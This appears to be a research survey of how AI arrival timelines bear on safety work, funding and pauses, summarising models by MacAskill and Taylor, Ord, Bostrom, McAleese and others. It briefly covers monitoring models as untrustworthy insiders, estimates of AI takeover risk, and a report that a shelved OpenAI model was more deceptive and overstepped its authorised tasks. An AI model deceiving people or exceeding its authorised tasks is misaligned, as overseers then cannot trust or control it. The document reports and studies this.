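The funder should prepare for 2035, although 2027 is more likely. An experienced researcher with the same forecast could lower the risk by 1.5 points in 2027 but only 1 point in 2035, when many other people will be doing similar work. The weights are then 0.53 for 2027 and 0.32 for 2035, so the researcher should prepare for 2027.

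### Reasons to prepare for an early arrival

If AI arrives in 2027, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each of them will matter more. Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to take the risk more seriously as years pass, and to spend more on it. Takeover is also more likely after an early arrival, mainly because the takeoff would probably be faster, so researchers would have more risk to remove. One reason to focus on later arrivals instead is that an early superintelligence would probably descend from today's models, which learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of human values. Later systems might come from a more dangerous training method.

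Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because people know roughly which companies would build the AI, how they would train it and which politicians would be in office. Many safety researchers work at those companies or collaborate with them. These researchers would probably have less influence over a project run by a government or one in China.

Another argument is that work for a late arrival can wait. A researcher who prepares for 2027 and sees the year pass quietly can switch to longer projects in 2028, but a researcher who prepares for 2035 cannot go back if AI arrives next year. The weights show how much this matters. Take a researcher whose weights happen to be the funder's, 0.35 for 2027 and 0.48 for 2035:

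1. Preparing for 2035 from the start is worth 0.48.
2. Preparing for 2027 first and switching in 2028 is worth 0.35 plus whatever remains of the 0.48 after a year's delay.
3. Switching is therefore better unless the delay would destroy more than about 72% of the value of the later work.

Few projects are this sensitive to a year's delay. However, the argument is much stronger for labour than for money, since a funder who spent everything preparing for AI to arrive in 2027 would have no money left for later dates.

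A higher risk may not make work more valuable. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, extra work achieves most when success and failure are about equally likely. On a logistic curve, the most common of this shape, the effect of extra work is proportional to c × (1 − c), where c is the conditional risk. People who agree that an early arrival is more dangerous can therefore disagree about which date to work on. Someone who puts the risk at 50% for an early arrival and 10% for a late one should expect extra work to achieve nearly three times as much if AI comes early. A pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 60% should expect it to achieve five times as much if AI comes late, because success is very unlikely if AI comes early.

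### Reasons to prepare for a late arrival

If AI arrives late, long projects have time to produce results and resources can grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large. Researchers would also know more. Some threats that now look important, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup, were first analysed publicly in detail only in the last few years.

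Growth in a funder's wealth helps less if the rest of the field is growing too. If results rise with the logarithm of total effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, a funder's impact depends on its share of the total. A funder whose wealth grows by 15% a year in a field that grows by 30% would have less than two-fifths of its present share after eight years.

Funders' wealth may also fail to grow if AI arrives late. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cites an estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the main funders of AI safety have much of their wealth invested in AI. A crash would probably go with slower progress, so a funder who holds AI shares while preparing for 2035 may be richest if AI arrives early and poorest if it arrives late.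 In the example above, the funder should switch to preparing for 2027 if the expected reduction in risk for 2035 falls from 1.5 points to below about 1.1.

A late arrival has other advantages for individuals. By 2035, someone now starting a career will be more senior, and a government that refuses to regulate AI may have lost office. Some work, such as negotiating an international agreement or building a community of researchers, has to begin long before it is useful because its steps must be done in sequence. The advice to leave late-arrival work until later does not apply to this kind of work.

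All this concerns work to prevent a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor separately consider work that would improve the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing coups or helping the public reason well. This work is wasted if AI takes over, so its leverage is the improvement it brings multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance were 60% for arrival in 2027 and 90% for 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much with the later arrival. MacAskill and Taylor could not tell whether the available improvements would be larger or smaller by then, but they tentatively advise people who do this work to prepare for dates around 2045.

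### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates for three dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds the AI, in a world much like the present one. In the 2035 case, an American project is still the most likely to build it, but China may be ahead, and society has had a decade to get used to AI at about its current level. In the 2045 case, the two countries are equally likely to lead.

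To estimate V, they assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from outcomes close to the best possible. Reaching such an outcome requires avoiding several failures in turn. The table gives each author's percentage for each step, assuming that no takeover happens and that the steps above it have gone well.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
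|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98.5 | 97 | 95.5 |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Avoiding bad reflection on those values, or failure to combine them with other people's | 50 | 55 | 40 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
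| **Value of the future, V** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's V is 1.29 times as high for 2035 as for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times as high. Someone should therefore prepare for 2027 instead of an equally likely 2035 only if they could lower the risk of takeover by at least 29% more than they could for 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The published ratios of 2035 to 2045 are 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's ratio appears to contain an error, because the four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The corrected ratio would be about 1.75.

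Taylor's values are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but this hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios between the values for different dates.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two steps. If those steps were equally likely for both dates, the ratio would fall to 1.04 on Taylor's figures and 1.06 on MacAskill's. They are also the hardest steps to estimate. Taylor calls the numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the last step.

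Taylor gives more reasoning for the first step. If AI arrives in 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance that a tiny group would then seize power there. For 2045, those chances fall to 35% and 7%. China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 50%, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. The main danger therefore shifts from an American coup in 2027 to Chinese dominance in 2045. If the two countries were equally prone to rule by a tiny group, 2045 would be slightly safer than 2035 in this respect.

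MacAskill and Taylor have serious doubts about the whole exercise. They first expected later arrival dates to lead to better futures, because a very early arrival seemed so chaotic. They now think they could easily have given 2027 the highest value if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day. They are more confident that V belongs in the calculation than they are in their numbers for it.

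Their advice differs by what people have to offer:

- **Experienced researchers and policymakers** who can begin at once should probably prepare for an early arrival. Skilled people would be scarcer than money, and the extra risk they could remove plausibly outweighs the lower value of the future.
- **Funders** should prepare for dates nearer 2035. Nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, since new projects need staff. If the takeoff is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can keep under control.

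When MacAskill and Taylor wrote this, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now only about one year away, so a researcher who starts now can remove less of the risk from a 2027 arrival than one who started then. But forecasters have since raised the probability of that arrival, so 2027 could now deserve more or less weight than it did then. The change is clearest for people who still need training, whose R for 2027 is now close to zero.

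### Ord's case for planning over a broad range

Choosing between 2027 and 2035 is a simplification, because nobody has to assume a single date. Ord argued in March 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. Another is that the experts' own forecasts are broad. At the time, Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would have done so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

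Ord divides Kokotajlo's March forecast by American presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would have ignored almost two-thirds of the probability.

He warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to use uncertainty as a reason to believe whichever credible date they like best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not act as if it won't erupt. The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is gone, which will probably happen only when AI is already transforming the world and few responses are left.

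Ord recommends hedging instead. He argues that society should put more effort into preparing for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, and may be betting on early arrival instead of insuring against it, though he is not sure.

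He worries most about the work that such a bet leaves out. By 2035 a financial crash may have ruined today's leading companies, China may be making its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. A proposal that has no chance today could then succeed. People who take this possibility seriously should be slower to plan around the people now in power, and should avoid claims that will discredit them if AI arrives late.

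Ord tests the idea on his own decision whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real effect on readers. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time and make the book too late, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He had once decided that there was no time for a second book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

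The 80% figure applies if the book delivers its whole benefit as soon as the five years are up. If the benefit built up evenly over another five years, and the rest of Ord's probability up to his 2038 median were spread evenly, the figure would be about 70%. Ord also discounts long projects because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. In some cases, this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

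The appeal to expert disagreement also has a weakness, because Todd found that most recent forecasters had expected too little progress. This is a reason to give the earlier dates in the range more weight than a plain average of expert forecasts would.

### The same project after November 2026

Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord in August for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord's median arrival date for AGI was still 2038, although he could not rule out arrival within nine months. The forecasts that followed METR's November report lead to a very different result for a five-year project.

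Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will outperform top experts before 2028. They give no probability for this happening by the end of 2031, when a five-year project begun today would finish. The table compares a five-year project with a one-year project, assuming that half of the remaining probability falls between 2028 and the end of 2031 and that this AI is equivalent to Ord's transformative AI.

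| Forecast | Value kept by a one-year project | Value kept by a five-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | More than 90% | 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues, lowest chance (35%) | 65% | 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues, highest chance (65%) | 35% | 18% |

Under the November forecasts, a five-year project loses between two-thirds and four-fifths of its value. But a one-year project also loses a good deal, so the longer project is still the better choice if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable. Ord observes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. To be a better choice than work that produces results in a month or two, a long project would have to be three to six times as valuable.

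A deliberate slowdown would help long projects. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays arrival until after 2031, the five-year project keeps 42% to 53% of its value.

The new forecasts also change the funder's choice between 2027 and 2035. If the funder raises the chance of automated AI research arriving in 2027 from 35% to 65%, and reduces the chance of 2035 proportionally to 13.5%, the weights become 0.65 for 2027 and 0.26 for 2035. The funder should now prepare for 2027, unless the money can achieve much less by then than the example assumes, which may well be the case with only a year left.

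Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, bases recommendations on the early forecasts. Jurkovic argues that if the median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028, people should choose work that can succeed within six to twelve months, and that most people in non-technical AI safety are not doing so. The most promising technical work for outside organisations would be to measure how far AI companies have automated their research and to investigate incidents and hidden capabilities. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, in case nobody slows development.

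Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted, and treats superintelligence in 2027 as a serious possibility but not as the baseline. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. Few single projects could avoid both faults, so this test works best as a standard for the field's whole collection of projects. That collection could include a six-month study in case AI arrives in 2027 and a five-year training scheme in case it takes longer.

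### Which event the timeline should measure

The right deadline depends on what the work is for. Of the events that Mowshowitz lists, the point of no return matters most to someone campaigning for a law, which must take effect before then. A technique for keeping AI under control has to be ready earlier, before a company runs the first system capable of taking over. Someone preparing for mass unemployment is concerned with economic effects, which could lag years behind the technology. The automation of AI research is hardly a deadline for research that people hope to hand over to AI, because most of the progress would come afterwards.

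Treating any of these events as a single deadline can also mislead, because important decisions about AI will be spread over years. Companies and governments have probably made some already, and will make others after AI has taken over most research. Someone planning a career needs to know how many of these decisions remain and how much they could influence each one.

Suppose someone can start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year degree that would make them 50% more effective. Suppose also that 20% of the decisions that matter, weighted by importance, fall before 2029.

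1. Starting the job now gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.
2. Taking the degree gives 0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the degree is better.
3. If one person has three times as much leverage before 2029, because so few others are involved, starting now gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4. The degree still gives 1.2, so the job is better.

Someone who treated 2028 as a deadline would have given the degree no value. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that someone who accepts an early arrival date may still need to consider leverage before turning down the degree.

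### Safety measures that developers can apply at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find arrival by 2030 plausible. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put its safety measures in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They concentrate on measures that fit into how developers already train and run models.

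The approach has two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge outputs that are too hard to check alone. In the second, developers assume this training has failed and treat the model as an untrustworthy insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

Shah and colleagues accept the flaws of practical, experiment-based methods because these methods are ready sooner. Other approaches might offer general theoretical guarantees, but may not be ready in time.

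The approach works only if AI improves without large jumps for a given increase in computing power and research effort. Developers can then test their safety measures on each generation of models and find mistakes before the next. Shah and colleagues allow for fast progress in calendar time, and they expect that AI may have to take over part of the safety work if research speeds up. But even smooth progress could be too fast for the tests. If a year's worth of improvement took a month, a safety team whose tests take six weeks would always be examining an old model.

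The approach also leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It covers AI that equals or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Postponing those risks is reasonable if superintelligence arrives years after such AI. If it arrives only a few months after, the measures are useful mainly for making the first automated safety researchers trustworthy enough to work on the new risks.

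### Foundational research that AI could finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that work on agent foundations can be a good choice even for people who expect AI soon. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices, and human researchers might take decades to turn it into a practical method. But once AI systems can do research well, people will have to tell them what to work on. An unfinished research programme gives people something definite to assign. Without one, they would depend more heavily on the AI's own judgment about what is worth pursuing. This argument applies even if there is no real chance that AI arrives late.

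If AI researchers work 100 times as fast as people, five years of human progress saves them only about 18 days. The value of early human work must therefore come from pointing them in a better direction or helping people check their results.

Commenters on the essay raise several conditions that have to hold:

- **Somebody must assign the work.** One commenter thinks a research programme that company leaders do not respect will never get AI labour, so its supporters should work on their credibility now. Another replies that outsiders can simply buy access to nearly the best models, as they do today. This could stop being true if companies keep their strongest models, or most of their computing power, for themselves.
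- **The AI must be trustworthy.** A misaligned AI might produce research that looks sound and is not. Shared standards for checking the results would reduce this danger, and people can develop those standards in advance.
- **The direction must be right.** A mistaken theory could lead AI researchers to build on a bad idea.
- **The work must beat the alternatives.** Every hour on distant theory is an hour not spent on studying current models or on policy.

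One critic guesses that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, even after allowing for help from AI. Three or four conditions, each with even odds, would have a similar effect, since the chance that all of them hold is between 6% and 13%. The critic also suspects that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold.

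If the argument is right, researchers should also write down their reasoning clearly enough for others to continue it, and postpone projects that mostly need programming until AI makes programming much easier. They should start early on work that needs a lot of calendar time. A commenter gives the example of research on ageing, where AI may analyse the data far faster than people can, but nobody can speed up the collection of measurements taken from the same people over decades.

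### Training new researchers

Training helps only if the trainees have time to do useful work afterwards. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual university and company routes. These programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and by October 2026 many had closed applications for the coming winter. Someone who decides to enter the field today may wait months to begin, and would have little of 2027 left after finishing.

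People who already have relevant skills can enter the field faster. The map includes a residency at Anthropic, lasting six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Efforts to increase the workforce for an early arrival should focus mainly on such people. Students are a better choice for an arrival in 2035, and they can later train others, which experienced recruits may not do. But the value of that growth depends on whether organisations have enough money and senior staff to employ them.

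Forethought gives other examples of work that suits particular dates. The table adds what each would need in order to succeed.

| Work | Arrival dates it suits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety plans that use existing methods | 2027 | A company willing to follow them under pressure |
| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 and 2045 | Time for students to become senior, and jobs for them |
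| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | 2035 and 2045 | Candidates who rise to more powerful posts and still care about the issue |
| A strong AI safety community in China | Mainly 2045 | Years of local institution-building, and Chinese developers near the front |

Some of this work is useful for more than one arrival date. Researchers who study current models to prepare for AI arriving in 2027 will be an experienced team by 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. Work aimed at 2045 helps much less if AI arrives in 2027. This is a reason to favour early dates somewhat more than the weights alone would justify, except where preparing for an early arrival causes harm later. For example, a company might use the prospect of early AI to justify building it faster.

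## How the case changes if the arrival date can be delayed

AI companies and governments partly control when advanced AI arrives, because they decide how fast to develop it. If they can postpone it, the severity of a possible catastrophe may be a reason for delay as well as for safety research.

### Delay as a rival and a complement to research

Efforts to delay advanced AI compete with safety research for funding. Suppose 10,000 safety researchers together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point a year, so that each lowers it by about 1 in a million. A campaign with a 1% chance of postponing advanced AI by a year would give the whole field a 1% chance of an extra year's work, which lowers the risk by an average of 1 in 10,000. On these invented numbers, the campaign achieves as much as 100 researchers do in a year, before counting the downsides of delay.

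The campaign's value also depends on how much the research achieves each year. If the field achieved twice as much, an extra year would be worth twice as much. If it achieved nothing, delay would help only in other ways, such as giving governments time to prepare.

How a company uses a pause matters for the same reason. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, a one-month pause at the start removes about 18% of the total hazard if the company moves its research computing power to safety. The pause removes about 8% if safety research keeps its usual share, and 4% if all the computing power goes to customers. If safety research achieves nothing, the pause raises the risk, because the current model stays in use for longer.

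### McAleese's framework

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk comes from a single dangerous event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks accumulate in the meantime, and a superintelligence with good goals could have removed many of them.

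McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he calculates that state risks add only 0.003 points a year. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years with little added risk. But engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8 points over a century, or roughly 0.08 points a year.

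If the risk from AI really fell by a full point every year, it would reach zero after 50 years. McAleese thinks that research may have diminishing returns, in which case the best date depends on the other risks. Suppose each year of research removes 2% of the AI risk that remains, which is one point in the first year:

| Years of delay | Risk from AI on arrival | Other risks accumulated | Total risk |
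|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 25 | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| 50 | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 125 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 200 | 1% | 16% | 17% |

The total risk is lowest with a delay of about 125 years, when one more year would raise the other risks by as much as it lowered the risk from AI. If research were faster and removed 4% a year, the best delay would fall to about 80 years and the total risk would be 8%. If instead the other risks were ten times as high, the best delay would be about 12 years.

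The 125 years should not be taken literally, because nobody has measured how fast research lowers the risk and no government could promise to enforce a ban for that long. McAleese also warns that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so small groups with no safety staff might eventually be able to build a superintelligence, and the risk from AI could rise. He favours slowing all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which would give safety research more time without letting the other risks grow as quickly.

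### Bostrom's model for people alive today

McAleese's total counts only whether humanity survives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts the years of life that people alive today can expect. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during surgery, but will probably die before long without it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make the operation safer, but the patient could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

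He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if:

**(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

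A company that can wait has a harder choice. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk saves more years of life than ordinary deaths cost. With Bostrom's assumptions, this means launching once the risk has fallen to:

**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)**

- m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
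- k is the rate at which safety work lowers the AI risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year.

The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a range of starting risks.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 1% risk at the start | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
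| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

If the starting risk is 50% and there is no safety progress, delay has no benefit. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is 3%. In this example, safety research makes delay worthwhile, but the best delay is shorter when research reduces the risk faster.

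Bostrom also varies how people value the extra years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. It rises to 1.1 years if people also value each extra year less than the one before.

The best length of delay depends heavily on which deaths are counted. For a 50% AI risk that falls by 2% a year, McAleese's framework gave a delay of about 125 years, while Bostrom's rule favours launching immediately. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of the population dies of ordinary causes each year, whereas the non-AI dangers in McAleese's framework lower humanity's chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

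The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but only by bringing many deaths forward from later decades. With a rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing of today's population, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to more than eight years.

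### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

Bostrom then divides the delay into the time before AGI exists and a pause between its completion and its wide deployment. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI is built, but during the pause they can test the actual system and use it in safety work, so he expects a burst of safety progress that soon fades.

In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause after AGI is built lasts nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

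If the decision-maker can also choose when AGI is completed, the best plan for either starting risk is to build it immediately instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

The preference for a late pause depends mainly on the assumed rates of progress, which are illustrative. It also depends on a developer being able to control a completed AGI and protect it from theft for months. In Gan's model, by contrast, an early pause is usually better. Bostrom accepts that the world could become more dangerous around the time AGI appears, which would shorten the best pause.

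He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists risks such as secret development, cheating on international agreements and a build-up of computing power that makes later progress more sudden.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this inadequate because policymakers may use the results before the other half of the analysis exists. The omission is large because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas they would lose very little if superintelligence arrived ten years late. Giving them even modest weight therefore favours a longer delay.

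By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should also have risked humanity's survival for any decent chance of a very long life. In its defence, governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now, so Bostrom's viewpoint is closer to ordinary politics than one that counts all future people equally.

Häggström's other objections apply even if only living people count. He doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and many of them care what happens after their deaths. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a patient choosing whether to have surgery.

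### Jones's model of growth against risk

Before his 2025 model of safety spending, Jones had studied how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, summarises and extends this earlier model. Society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption grows quickly, but there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should switch it off when:

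**Value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

The value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about six in the United States today. It rises as extra consumption loses value, at a rate that depends on θ, the measure of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner also use. For an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption:

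| θ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever θ is.

The extinction risk that infinite growth would justify depends on θ. With a θ of 1, the benefit of consumption has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. With a θ of 2, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life from six units to seven, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven if the alternative were a world that never grows.

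Longer lives don't lose value in the same way in Jones's model, and Bostrom notes that longer lives greatly increase the risk people should accept. This explains much of the difference between the two models, since the benefits in Bostrom's model come mainly from longer life.

Houlden adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of added safety. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%.

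### Christiano's call for a pause

In November 2026, Christiano called for a pause as a private citizen, though he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview published on November 16, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that, without a slowdown, superintelligence arriving within the year would carry a takeover risk of more than 30%.

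He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives more of his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. During a fast takeoff, a company may need to slow down because it is losing control of its models.
2. Its security is too weak to protect its methods. Unsophisticated intruders recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms.
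3. A rival that stole the models or methods could race ahead, making it very costly for the company to slow down.
4. Better security would take at least some months, and possibly six to 12, so companies should stop improving the algorithms now.

Even someone who agrees with Bostrom that a late pause is more useful has a reason to pause early, because a late pause may be impossible without better security.

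The proposal also does well by Bostrom's standard. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive now and end all deaths from disease and ageing, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of humanity. A year's pause would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If there is a 10% chance of a takeover that would kill everyone, cutting that risk by a tenth would be more than enough.

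### Arguments against pausing now

Christiano admits that few people share his view. One objection is that he expects superintelligence too soon. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up by many orders of magnitude within three years with roughly fixed computing power. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and one worry raised in the discussion is that people would still not understand what is at stake. Erdil's estimate weakens the case for stopping this year, but even a 10% chance is a strong reason to fix security before the speed-up begins.

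Other critics worry about competitors. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading companies need their lead to take demanding precautions, and would lose it to less careful companies by pausing. He was writing two weeks before Christiano's interview, in response to calls for companies to stop regardless of what others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited pause, in which one company stops training frontier models, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would lose part of its lead but use the time for safety work.

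That lead may be too short for the safety work required. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. In his model, a company needs at least 17 months with all its computing power on safety to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month throughout the takeoff. Adding a year's delay to an 18-month takeoff gives the company 30 months, but it also has to develop the models in that time. It can stay within both the risk limit and the 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

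Others fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a stop. But in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people will not forget a technology with such large benefits. The fear applies more to an open-ended ban than to a pause of six to 12 months on one kind of research, although investors could react badly to either.

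Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause but wants companies to move more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. He has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

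### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has already held back a model on safety grounds. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

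The decision is evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release despite strong competition. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that by November 19 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google also had new models. Customers had waited only a month or two for a successor, and OpenAI's competitors had not paused.

Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can still study the unreleased model, use it internally and train the next one. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the main stage of training a new model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Holding back one release would probably delay the field by even less. Delaying the arrival date by months would require several leading companies to slow their research.
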